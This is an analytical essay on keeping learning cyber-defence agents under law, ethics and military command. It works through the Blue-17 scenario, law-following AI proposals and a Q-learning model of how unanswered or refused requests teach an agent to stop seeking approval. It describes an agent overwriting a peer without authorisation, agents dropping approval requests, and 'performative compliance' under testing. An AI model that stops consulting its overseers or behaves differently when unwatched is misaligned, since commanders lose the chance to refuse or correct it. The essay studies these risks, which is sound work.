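# Keeping Learning Software Agents Within Law, Ethics and the Chain of Command

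## An agent that learns while its commander cannot be reached

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human intervention at each step. It acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organisation, and usually answers to a commander, a person or another computer with authority to instruct it or approve its actions. Where several authorities exist, a chain of command determines whose instruction prevails. Some agents also learn, so their behaviour changes with experience after release. Designers want this because they cannot foresee every situation, but learning can also erode behaviour they meant to keep, such as obeying a rule or asking before taking a drastic step.

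Military cyber defence is a hard case because the agent may be unable to reach its commander. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), all of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, used an invented example to warn about what such an agent might learn. The example is set in the Internet of Battlefield Things, the Army's name for the connected sensors, vehicles, phones and computers that a force takes into the field.

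### The Blue-17 scenario

Blue-17 is a cyber-defence agent that a human operator has installed on one friendly device, such as an Android phone. Its peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each guard a different device. All three answer to Blue-C2, a command and control (C2) node. Their adversary is Red-35, a piece of malware.

At the start, Blue-17 is monitoring network traffic and scanning logs. At 0.1 seconds Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed. At 0.2 seconds Red-35 begins its work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts a probable compromise. At 0.22 seconds Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions and for verification of the threat. It encrypts the message, splits it into small segments, hides these in ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes to a node whose network address keeps changing. These measures are meant to keep the enemy from intercepting the request or finding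 the node. No reply comes, so at 3 seconds Blue-17 messages Blue-19 and Blue-23 instead. Both have the message by 5 seconds, but no reply reaches Blue-17, and at 10 seconds it stops waiting.

At 12 seconds, Blue-17 acts alone. It had asked for verification before any destructive step, and its confidence in the diagnosis is still low, so it diverts Red-35 and its traffic into a honeypot, a decoy system where a defender can watch what an attacker does. At 23 seconds, a reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 rejects the message and concludes that the enemy may have compromised Blue-23. At 28 seconds, it quarantines Blue-23's software, and 0.3 seconds later it starts to overwrite that software with a fresh copy of itself. These times only illustrate the order of events and do not represent the speed of any real system.

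Blue-17 asks before it moves against Red-35, but the timeline shows no request to Blue-C2 before it disables a fellow agent, which is arguably the graver step. The paper attributes this to the "extreme seriousness" of the situation. People wrote the script, so no learning is involved, but it is a little striking that they left out the request so easily.

### Four ways a request can end

An agent's request to its commander can bring approval, refusal, a late reply or silence. A refusal, even in the middle of a fight, shows that the chain of command is working, because someone with authority received the request and decided against it. A late reply arrives after the agent has stopped waiting. It shows that the channel for requests and replies works but is too slow, and it may forbid something the agent has already done.

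Silence is the hardest to interpret because Blue-17 cannot tell its possible causes apart. The enemy may be jamming the link, or the agent's own side may be keeping radio silence. The request or the answer may have been lost. The node may be busy or destroyed.

In the scenario, Blue-17 hears nothing from its commander or Blue-19, and receives a late, apparently forged reply from Blue-23. It never receives an approval or a refusal. An agent that recorded only whether asking had helped would not distinguish silence from a forged reply, or a commander's considered refusal from a jammed radio.

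### Why give the agent latitude at all

If the agent had to wait for orders, an enemy could switch off the defence by jamming the link. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, expects communications between a vehicle and the rest of its force to be "limited and intermittent at best", because of jamming and because the force may need radio silence to avoid detection. He also guesses that a brigade fighting in a large city might be among a million connected devices per square kilometre. The soldiers present, he adds, would have neither the skills nor the time to defend their own share of them.

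*When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) also argues that the pace and complexity of attacks will overwhelm the people who monitor them. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023), notes that sophisticated malware may cut or fake a system's link to its remote monitoring centre as one of its first actions, and that some attacks require a response within seconds or less.

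Kott doubts that live human intervention would help even over a working link. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car as a pedestrian steps out. He thinks supervisors do better to adjust the agent's goals, criteria and constraints at a deliberate pace. Yet the same chapter says that safety may in exceptional cases require the agent to contact a remote controller, and it calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth. So the case for letting an agent act alone still depends on a communication channel that the agent will use when it can.

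These are planning assumptions about future wars, and Kott wrote or co-wrote every work in which they appear, so the agreement among those works is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent was also hypothetical. Kott wrote in 2018 that the AI of the day could not operate intelligently on such a battlefield, and Théron and Kott put everyday military use 10 to 15 years off.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), which reports on a NATO workshop held in Prague in October 2017, shows some dissent within the same circle. One contribution leaves open whether autonomous agents are worth the trouble where links are unreliable and decisions have to be accurate. Another says that researchers disagreed about learning. Some wanted to build in boundaries from the start, while others wanted to leave the learning mechanism unconstrained until simulation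 had shown what it could discover.

### What the controller was meant to be able to do

The fullest plan for an agent like Blue-17 came from a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the functions such an agent needs, so that different nations can build compatible ones. A remote controller, human or automated, should be able to observe the agent fully, direct it, modify its actions and update its software. On request, the agent must also report data that the controller can use to judge whether to trust it. These requirements apply only when conditions permit, and the group concedes that remote control will often be impossible.

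*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes conditions as events unfold. Jamming the link removes control, but command remains in effect through the goals and rules that the agent took with it. These can become outdated. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, expects priorities and rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when and how it may attack) to change rapidly during operations.

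The architecture also includes a step-by-step example in which an agent notices an application behaving suspiciously in a sandbox, an isolated area for testing software, and asks the command node whether to delete it. If an authenticated order comes back, the agent checks whether it can carry it out, answers "will do" or "cannot do" with a reason, makes a plan, executes it and reports the result. If no response comes, the agent makes a "local decision", and the example sets no limit on what that decision may be.

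Elsewhere, the document requires the agent to observe the rules of engagement and allows it to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. Blue-17's treatment of Blue-23 appears to break the second rule, even though Kott and colleagues reprint the scenario in an appendix. The architecture does allow an agent to copy itself to another friendly computer under exceptional and well-specified conditions, which may be how the editors reconciled the scenario with this rule.

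De Lucia and colleagues call Blue-17 fully autonomous because no human intervenes at any point. They also describe a semi-autonomous version, which would contact the node and wait for instruction whenever its confidence in a detection was low or moderate. The workshop report by Kott and colleagues offers a finer scale, built around how much contact each action requires:

- Some actions are reflexes that the agent performs without orders, possibly without reporting them, and that the operator cannot override.
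- For others the agent needs an order, but if none arrives it follows a default that the operator knows in advance.
- For a third group no default is possible, and the agent must wait for outside information. The report's example is targeting a missile over the horizon with satellite data.
- Where the agent cannot do the job itself, it delegates to another agent or to a person.

The default in the second group is a fallback rule, set in advance, for what the agent may do when no reply comes. Blue-17 has a list of whom to ask next, but the scenario mentions no rule for what it may do if no one answers.

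### How such an agent would learn

De Lucia and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the results. The designers supply a reward, a number that training pushes the agent to maximise. In the paper's example, Blue-17 receives a positive reward for the course of action that defeated Red-35. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many learning agents also keep action values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow a given action in a given situation.

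The NATO architecture contains a toy example. A neural network takes in the agent's last two actions and what the agent observed after each, and puts out one number for each of three possible next actions: 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79. The agent takes the third action. One way to arrive at such numbers is Q-learning, which Kott and colleagues think could suit the problem, though they doubt that it trains well on long plans with complicated timing. In its standard form the agent revises its estimate Q after taking action a in situation s:

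Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The formula does not include the reason for a low reward, so a request blocked by jamming and a request the commander refused can lower the same estimate.

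Agents explore, sometimes trying an action that currently looks worse, because an agent that always takes the highest-valued action never finds out whether the others have improved. A constraint, unlike a reward, is a limit on behaviour that the agent may not trade away for any gain. If the designers merely subtract points for destroying a peer's software, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh the penalty.

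Designers can also put asking into the reward itself. An appendix to the report by Kott and colleagues does so for a small demonstration agent called AGENTX, which manages decoy servers:

R = a (attacks on decoys / attacks on real servers) + b (resources freed / total resources) + c (justified calls for help / false alarms)

The weights a, b and c set the importance of each part. A call counts as justified if the agent was reacting to a real attack, whether or not anybody answered. AGENTX would therefore get credit for a justified call that nobody answered, which the reward sketched for Blue-17 does not provide. The appendix proposes a test but reports no test results. The arithmetic is also flawed, because the last term is undefined until the agent has raised a false alarm.

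The timing of the learning also matters. The architecture allows for agents that do not learn during a mission, agents that only gather information for later, and agents that change their behaviour in the field. Only the last kind could stop asking halfway through a mission. But De Lucia and colleagues want agents to upload records of their successes and failures to a central repository from which other agents would learn, so a bad lesson from one jammed mission could spread to agents that were not part of it.

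### The warning

Agents "should be free to learn, act, and propagate", De Lucia and colleagues write, but designers should think carefully about how to make sure that they still respect the law, ethical policy and the chain of command. Blue-17 might learn, for instance, that requests to Blue-C2 are "generally fruitless and should not be attempted". This could easily happen in their scenario, because Blue-17's only request to Blue-C2 fails, while what it does alone succeeds and earns the reward. The paper does not calculate how many failed requests it would take, which depends on how often requests succeed and what the agent loses by making them.

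While the link is jammed, an agent might be right to learn to stop asking its commander before it acts. This becomes harmful if the agent still doesn't ask once the link is back. The commander then loses the chance to refuse an action, and may not notice, because an agent that has stopped asking looks much the same from the command node as one that has nothing to ask.

This is a single example, given in one sentence of a discussion section. The paper reports no experiment and offers no remedy beyond saying that a fully autonomous agent must be able to operate within an appropriate command structure. It gives more detailed proposals for self-copying, a risk already shown by the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which spread beyond their intended networks. It suggests requiring a certain number of nodes to approve before an agent moves to a new device, and using boundary rules to detect a copy outside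 its network and trigger its removal or self-destruction. It also suggests adapting research on limiting the spread of malware in mobile networks. The paper says these ideas need more research, but it does not mention that the approval rule depends on the same contested network that failed Blue-17. It proposes nothing comparable for an agent that has learned to stop asking.

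## What law, ethics and command each require

The warning about Blue-17 lists law, ethical policy and the chain of command together, but different people set each of these limits. Legislatures and courts make law, companies and government departments write ethical policies, and commanders give orders. An agent can therefore stay within one limit while breaking another. Legal scholars and military theorists have written a good deal about what the limits are, but their work cannot show whether an agent keeps to them, especially after it has learned from a run of unanswered requests.

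### The duty to refuse an illegal order

Existing law places duties on people, and on organisations that act through people. If a software agent unlawfully deletes files, a court can ask whether its developer, owner or user is to blame, but the agent itself has broken no legal duty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that fulfil those duties even when a principal orders or rewards breaking them.

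They contrast such an agent, which treats the law as a constraint, with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and treats the law as one more term in its reward. A henchman avoids crimes that would probably land its principal in court, but it breaks the law when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty.

The distinction comes from an old argument in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know only what the courts will do to him, while H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that designers can make software behave as though it accepted a rule in Hart's sense, not that it can actually do so.

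The main precedent for O'Keefe and colleagues is agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must generally obey the principal, but only when the instructions are lawful. The agent remains personally liable for an unlawful act that the principal ordered, and no court will enforce a promise to commit one. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that agency law developed on the assumption that every agent already has an independent duty to obey the law. That assumption fails for software, because someone who wants a clerk to destroy evidence must find one willing to risk prison, while a program faces no such risk.

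Government relies on the same assumption. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief, and civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues use an invented prison case to show how a victim can lose legal recourse when software replaces an official. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the example assumes that the state is immune.

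The proposal depends on checks before release because the threat of punishment does not work on software in the usual way. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them official power. The longer article adds enforcement ideas, such as letting courts set aside regulatory directives issued by henchmen, or building chips that run only certified agents.

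Certification is poorly suited to a learning agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique that accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part, suggests that any material retraining could trigger a new compliance review. An agent that learns in the field would need such reviews continually, and if jamming caused it to learn bad behavior, the same jamming would keep reviewers from seeing the change.

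Hernandez Delgado shows that legal duties without legal personhood already exist. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, but regulators can supervise and sanction them, and they hold separate assets from which a fine can be paid. An AI agent with its own pool of assets could likewise compensate its victims. It is less clear that a fine would change the agent's behaviour unless someone built the fine into its reward. The agent would then weigh the fine against the gain from breaking the law, as a henchman does.

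### Vague laws, several countries and no state of mind

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and do not ask them to obey every law. They would let an agent run some legal risk, partly because even good lawyers often can't predict how a law applies. In the forum discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, a critic argued that an agent built to follow human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The later article answers that law has more legitimacy than a developer's idea of good values, because people in a democracy have at least had a say in the law and have had little say in the developer's values.

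The agent must still work out what the law means. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach a wildly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, which ties its judgment to a human authority. The prediction must exclude some ways of winning a case, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. They also point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court. This seems a serious difficulty for a military cyber-defence agent, because its operations are often secret and may never produce a court case on which to base a prediction.

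*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) replies that lawyers have far more practice with vague language than AI developers do. Judges use precedent, tests for balancing competing interests, and canons, which are standard rules for reading a text. The paper cites He and colleagues, who explored whether canons could reduce ambiguity in the written principles that developers use to train models. It concedes that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgments that some legal methods demand.

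Hernandez Delgado sees a deeper problem. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find the closest thing to a forbidden action that the wording still permits. To follow the law's spirit instead, it has to infer the law's purpose, which takes the same contested moral judgment that the proposal was meant to avoid. This is a good objection, though perhaps not a fatal one, because a court can correct an agent's reading of a statute, while no comparable body can correct its reading of human values. But the correction comes afterwards, when the agent may already have deleted something irreplaceable.

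It is also unclear which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the country where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. Legislators, courts, developers or users might have the power to choose among them. The paper's technical suggestions include location data, jurisdiction rules written into the agent's instructions, and a regularly updated legal database that the agent can consult as it works. A cyber-defence agent in a multinational force might need all three, but when it lost its communications link, it would stop receiving legal updates and follow the law as it stood at last contact.

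Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and nobody has settled what this means for software. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several workarounds without endorsing any. A court could infer a mental state from the circumstances, as some scholars propose for corporations. Or lawmakers could drop the mental element and forbid the act alone, so that an agent obeys the law against deceptive business practices if it never makes false statements to obtain property. A middle option is to ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. This last test looks the most workable for Blue-17, because a court could ask whether the evidence justified wiping Blue-23's software without having to decide what Blue-17 intended.

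*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises a different concern, that existing law was not developed for actors with the speed and scale of AI agents. Kolt and colleagues respond that applying human laws to AI agents could act as a "throttle", slowing them enough for people to monitor what they do and step in. This might work well in an office, but in cyber defence it would take away the speed that Blue-17 was wanted for.

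Using law-following agents at scale also gives courts unusual power. If every agent updated its behaviour after a ruling, one eccentric district judge could redirect all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also accept that some disobedience probably helps a legal system evolve, which is an argument against perfect compliance even if engineers could achieve it.

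At present they can't. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to look lawful during testing but behaves differently once oversight weakens. A later section covers experiments on language models that bear on how real that danger is. The proposal remains a research programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects the ideas of more than forty scholars and does not try to state a consensus.

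### Limiting what the software can do

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for engineering that meets it, rather than imposing rules for humans on software, which they think is a mistake. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. If a bank's API rejects transfers above a certain sum, an agent can't make one, regardless of how it interprets the law.

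They also rely on training that steers models away from harmful behaviour, though they think computer scientists have neglected the agent's duty of loyalty and the problem of conflicts of interest. They want agents to explain themselves both afterwards and early enough for a user to prevent a mistake. An advance explanation helps only if someone is there to read it, so that part of the scheme depends on a working communication channel.

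Both sides of the dispute with O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to prevent wrongs instead of relying on punishment. They differ over whether the agent itself should have legal duties and exercise legal judgment. Software limits are easier to check, and they don't depend on what the agent has learned. But Blue-17 needs permission to delete software, and an interface can't readily distinguish a lawful deletion from an unlawful one. A commander who gives an unlawful order may also control the permissions. The two approaches can be combined, and Kolt and colleagues include a version of each. They would have agents comply with the content of the law and would also borrow structures from agency law, such as its rules on when an agent may delegate work to a sub-agent.

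### Ethical policies and who writes them

Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound". An agent can deceive, humiliate or endanger people without breaking the law, so developers and governments add written policies. The best-known examples are the documents AI companies write for their models, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

The company decides what goes into these documents and can revise them without a legislative process. Kolt and colleagues object that the choices are often opaque and that the public has little say in them. Violating a company's policy also has different consequences from breaking the law. During training, people or other AI systems score the model's output against the policy, and the developer adjusts the model. After release, a filter may block a forbidden output. A court need not be involved unless the conduct is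 also illegal.

The principles written for AI models vary greatly in precision. Kolt and colleagues note that a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short scenarios to explain it. Claude's original constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and it gave limited guidance on what to do when its values conflicted. Anthropic tried to remedy this in its 2026 revision. OpenAI arranges the rules in its Model Spec into a hierarchy called the "chain of command" and requires its models to comply with applicable law. Kolt and colleagues still expect difficult cases in which a model has to decide which rule or value takes priority.

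Law and ethics can conflict in two ways. A policy may forbid something that the law allows, and the duty proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues then gives the agent no ground for refusing a cruel but lawful order. The law may also be unjust. Hernandez Delgado observes that laws can lag behind social change or reflect the biases of dominant groups. Kolt and colleagues rest their case largely on democracies under the rule of law, and it is much weaker elsewhere. An agent that put legality above everything would not reliably act ethically under a government that had made persecution legal.

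### What a commander can demand

Orders change faster than laws or policies, and they come from people closer to the agent. The U.S. Department of Defense definition reprinted in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* gives a "properly designated commander" authority over the forces assigned or attached for a mission. An order's validity therefore depends on who gave it, to whom, and on its content. If the link is working, a commander could use the remote controls in the NATO design to correct a disobedient agent.

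*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) lists goals, priorities, rules and constraints as the parts of a commander's intent. A commander also assigns roles, responsibilities and relationships, which would set the scope of an agent's authority. Commanders tend to state their intent vaguely and leave assumptions unspoken. The article argues that machines need formal and specific instructions that people will find "difficult and infuriating" to supply.

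This part of the article is out of date. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can already reason about ordinary legal language with some reliability, so commanders may no longer have to write their intent as formal rules. But even an agent that reads orders well won't find assumptions in them that the commander left unstated.

Kott and Alberts expect machines to identify inconsistent goals, but they don't say which goal should prevail or discuss unlawful orders. They list the need for higher approval, "actual or perceived", among the things that slow people down when plans must change, and they expect machines to adjust much faster. If agents are judged by how fast they adjust, one that has learned to stop asking for approval might look like an improvement.

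Kott and Alberts say that the right to make a decision should depend on competence, the ability to interact with others, and access to the necessary information. Jamming takes away the ability to interact and usually some of the information. By these criteria, an isolated agent's authority should arguably shrink at the moment when the NATO design allows it to make a "local decision".

The testing paper adds that agents can acquire authority without anyone granting it. An agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information is available for command decisions, and so exercises a decision right. By the same reasoning, if Blue-17 stops querying Blue-C2, it has made a decision about its own supervision that no commander delegated.

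Military doctrine makes this harder to resolve, because it also values initiative. Under mission command, a commander states an intent and expects subordinate units to use their judgment in carrying it out. IoBT REIGN, a research programme on networks of battlefield devices, treats it as an open question how to reconcile mission command with units with fewer people and more machines.

### An order to delete evidence

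Suppose a commander orders an agent to delete security logs that a court has told the army to preserve. The link is working, the order has a valid signature, and the agent has permission to delete files.

O'Keefe and colleagues would have the agent refuse. Ordinary agency law supports them, because a principal can't authorise an agent to do what the principal may not lawfully do. The agent acts for the army, and the army may not destroy the logs, so the commander could not authorise the agent to delete them. OpenAI's rule that its models must comply with applicable law also supports refusal. Desai and Riedl's approach would suggest building the refusal into the log server, which could reject the deletion whoever asked for it.

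The commander might answer that government lawyers have approved the order. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require government agents to refuse such an interpretation. An agent that defers is a weak check on an executive that wants to break the law, but one that refuses is overruling the government's lawyers on a question they may understand better.

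The agent must also tell the commander that it is refusing. The two replies in the NATO example, "will do" and "cannot do", don't quite describe an agent that can delete the logs but won't. A commander who receives only "cannot do" may look for a technical fault or give the job to another agent. Kott and Alberts note that intruders may compromise a machine's perceptions and decisions, so the commander must also consider whether the enemy caused the refusal. If the agent named the rule in its reply, someone would at least have something to check.

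Reporting upward is harder to derive from these texts. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification from its principal, but here the obvious person to ask is the commander who gave the unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a single human principal for simplicity, but acknowledge that more complicated arrangements are probably more realistic. A chain of command is one such arrangement. The nearest precedent in their article comes from company law, which requires directors to monitor for violations by others acting for the company. An agent built on that model might alert the commander's superior, but someone would have to specify which superior and when the agent may bypass the commander.

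Reporting to the court would go further still. Under the definition O'Keefe and colleagues use, a law-following agent "refrains" from acts it believes are illegal. It could meet that standard by leaving the logs alone and telling nobody. Contacting an outsider is a separate act that might disclose secrets, and the agent might have misunderstood the law. There may be cases where the agent should contact an outsider anyway, but its duty to refuse doesn't establish who should authorise the contact.

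If the link fails before the agent can reply, the agent should still leave the logs alone, because it can obey a prohibition without replying. The lack of an answer matters more for a required action, something the agent must do in given circumstances, such as asking for approval before it deletes software. The agent can send the request, but it can't obtain the approval. Agency law's duty to seek clarification helps little when the principal can't answer, and Kott and Alberts do not consider the case of a commander who is out of reach.

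O'Keefe and colleagues ask how often agents should "check in" with their principals. They consider this an important design choice but leave it outside their proposal, which concerns whether agents obey the law in general. An agent could therefore obey every criminal statute and still learn to stop asking Blue-C2. To prevent that, a law, a written policy or a standing order has to require the agent to ask and include a fallback rule for when no reply comes.

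## Theory: how failed requests teach an agent to stop asking

A standing order to ask can conflict with what the agent learns from asking. De Lucia and colleagues warned that Blue-17 might come to treat requests as "generally fruitless", but they did not work through how it would learn this. A small example with invented numbers shows the steps.

### When asking stops paying

An agent meets a series of similar incidents. In each, it can act alone at once, which earns a reward of 6, or ask its commander first. Asking reduces the reward by 1, to account for the time lost and the risk that the enemy notices the message. If the commander replies, the agent acts on the reply and earns 10 minus 1, or 9. This reward is higher because the commander knows things the agent doesn't. If no reply comes, the agent acts alone and earns 6 minus 1, or 5.

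If replies come with probability p, the average reward for asking is

10p + 6(1 − p) − 1 = 5 + 4p

Asking is worth more than the 6 from acting alone only if p is above 0.25. This threshold is the reward lost by asking (1) divided by the reward a reply adds (4). Over a good link, with p at 0.9, asking is worth 8.6. Under jamming, with p at 0.1, it is worth 5.4, so an agent that maximises reward should act alone.

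The agent doesn't know p, so it has to learn from the rewards it receives. Suppose it uses the Q-learning rule given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each incident is separate, so the term for later situations drops out. After each incident, the agent moves the chosen option's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. In the next incident, it chooses the option with the higher estimate.

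Suppose the agent has spent a long time on the good link and values asking at 8.6 when the jamming begins. If the enemy blocks every reply, each request returns 5, and the estimate falls below 6 after 13 requests. If one request in ten gets an answer, and each update uses the average reward instead of the actual one, it takes 16 requests. The agent then stops asking, having correctly learned that acting alone is better by 0.6 per incident while the jamming lasts.

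### Why the agent does not recover

Now the jamming ends and p rises to 0.9. Asking is worth 8.6 again, so the agent loses 2.6 in every incident where it acts alone. But it revises its estimate of an option only when it takes that option, so it keeps acting alone, receives the 6 it expected, and learns nothing about the link.

The usual remedy is random exploration. Suppose the agent picks one of its two actions at random in 1% of incidents. Half of those picks are requests, so it sends one request in every 200 incidents on average. Suppose the jamming lasted long enough for these random requests to pull the estimate down to 5.4. With average-reward updates, the first request after the link returns raises the estimate to 5.72, and the second raises it to 6.008. Two requests are therefore enough for the agent to start asking again, but it needs about 400 incidents to send them, which takes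 more than a year at one incident a day.

Actual rewards vary around their average. There is an 81% chance that both requests get replies, and then two are enough. If one goes unanswered, the agent needs at least a third. After a short jam, the estimate may still be only just below 6, so a single answered request is enough, but even that takes about 200 incidents.

Denrell and March (2001) called this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers its mistake, but one that underrates an option avoids it and so doesn't discover its mistake.

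An agent can learn to stop asking even if the link doesn't change. Suppose p is always 0.3, which makes asking worth 6.2 and therefore the right choice. If the agent has estimated this value exactly, two failed requests in a row will lower its estimate to 5.972, and it will stop asking. There is a 49% chance that its next two requests both fail.

An agent that asked less often after silence, instead of stopping altogether, would do better but would still tend to underrate asking. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) proves that the bias remains when a bad impression only reduces the number of further tries. One of its theorems covers learners that give a fixed weight to the latest result, as the agent in this example does. In a numerical illustration, each learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It draws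 ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of them are negative.

More careful statistics help only partly. Denrell finds that Bayesian learners, which weigh each result against their prior expectations and the amount of evidence they have, are unbiased on average. But most of them still underestimate the option if they sample more after good results. His proof assumes bell-shaped distributions. A request either gets a reply or doesn't, so the proof doesn't strictly apply here, though a similar result seems likely.

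There is evidence of the hot stove effect in people, including the laboratory experiments that Denrell cites. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) also cites studies in which people were poor at noticing that their options had changed, possibly because they relied too much on their first experiences. These findings suggest that the mechanism is real, but they don't show how often it would affect a software agent.

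### A reward that leaves out the purpose of asking

The agent in the example values a request only for what the reply adds to its success. Its commander also wants the chance to say no, and a record that the agent sought authority. Suppose that seeking authority is worth 2 to the designer, even if no reply comes. Asking is then worth 7 + 4p to the designer, which is more than 6 even if p is zero, so the agent should always ask.

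But the designer left those 2 points out of the reward, so the agent still compares 5 + 4p with 6 and stops asking when p is below 0.25. Exploration can't fix this, because even an agent that knew p exactly would make the same choice.

A request that gets no answer may still be worth something. A commander keeping radio silence may have received it without being able to reply. If jamming destroys the message, the commander has no chance to refuse, so the request's value is open to doubt, but the agent's log of it may survive. The value need not be as high as 2, since anything above 1 makes asking right at every p.

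De Lucia and colleagues come close to recommending a reward with this flaw. They suggest a positive reward for Blue-17's success against Red-35, but Blue-17 acted alone. A reward for defeating malware is the same whether or not anyone approved the method. If the agent can win alone, acting on a reply also earns 6 instead of 10, and asking is worth 5 however good the link is. The agent would learn not to ask even over a perfect channel, which is the lesson De Lucia and colleagues warn against.

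A bonus for succeeding alone would also discourage asking. In the original example, a bonus of 1 for every solo success, including those that follow an unanswered request, raises the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.33. With a bonus of 3, asking is never worthwhile.

The shared records that the paper proposes have a similar gap, because it does not mention recording whether anyone authorised an agent's countermeasures. Another agent could learn from Blue-17's success without learning that Blue-17 lacked approval. The paper offers its reward only as an example, though, and designers could add a term for asking, as the proposal for AGENTX did.

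### Silence and refusal as lessons

Suppose now that the link is perfect and every request gets an answer, but the commander refuses 60% of them. After a refusal the agent obeys and takes some milder step that earns 2. Asking is then worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 4.2

This is less than the 6 for acting alone, so the agent stops making requests through a channel that works. It would do so whenever the commander refused more than 37.5% of its requests.

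A refusal is a much stronger lesson than silence. The table shows how one request changes the agent's estimate of the value of asking if that estimate starts at 6.

| Result of the request | Reward after the cost of asking | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 9 | 6.3 |
| Silence | 5 | 5.9 |
| Refusal | 1 | 5.5 |

When a request goes unanswered, the agent loses only the effort of asking, because it can then do what it would have done without asking. A refusal takes that option away, so it lowers the estimate five times as much.

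If replies come with probability p and 60% of them are refusals, asking is worth 5 − 0.8p. Its value falls as the link improves, from 4.92 under jamming (p = 0.1) to 4.2 over a perfect link. An agent with this reward does better when it can't reach its commander, so it would have no incentive to repair the link even if it could.

The agent should also learn different things from silence and refusal. Silence is evidence about the channel, which goes out of date when the channel changes, while a refusal is evidence about what the commander will allow. An agent that understood refusals would make different proposals, and more of them would succeed. The agent in the example can't change its proposals because it can only choose whether to ask.

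The comparison with 6 is also misleading because the agent gets the full reward for acting alone, even in the 60% of incidents where the commander would have said no. Presumably the commander would have had a reason, such as harm that the reward doesn't include. If an action the commander would have refused is really worth less than 3, asking is the better choice, but the agent can't learn this from a reward that omits the harm.

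### Silence in one place, generalised to all

An agent may also apply what it learned in one place to places where it isn't true. Suppose 90% of its incidents occur in a jammed district, where p is 0.1, and the other 10% at a depot, where p is 0.9. If it keeps a single estimate for asking, that estimate reflects an average p of 0.18. Asking then appears to be worth 5.72, so the agent stops asking everywhere, including at the depot, where asking is worth 8.6.

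An agent with separate estimates would stop asking in the district and continue at the depot. In the Q-learning formula, whether the estimates are separate depends on what the situation s includes. Designers might leave out the agent's location or the condition of the link, or a neural network might receive this information and fail to use it. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a comparable problem in people, who often attend to only some features of the things they are sorting. Its simulations show how this can produce a lasting bias in their choices, and it reports an experiment that found evidence of such a bias.

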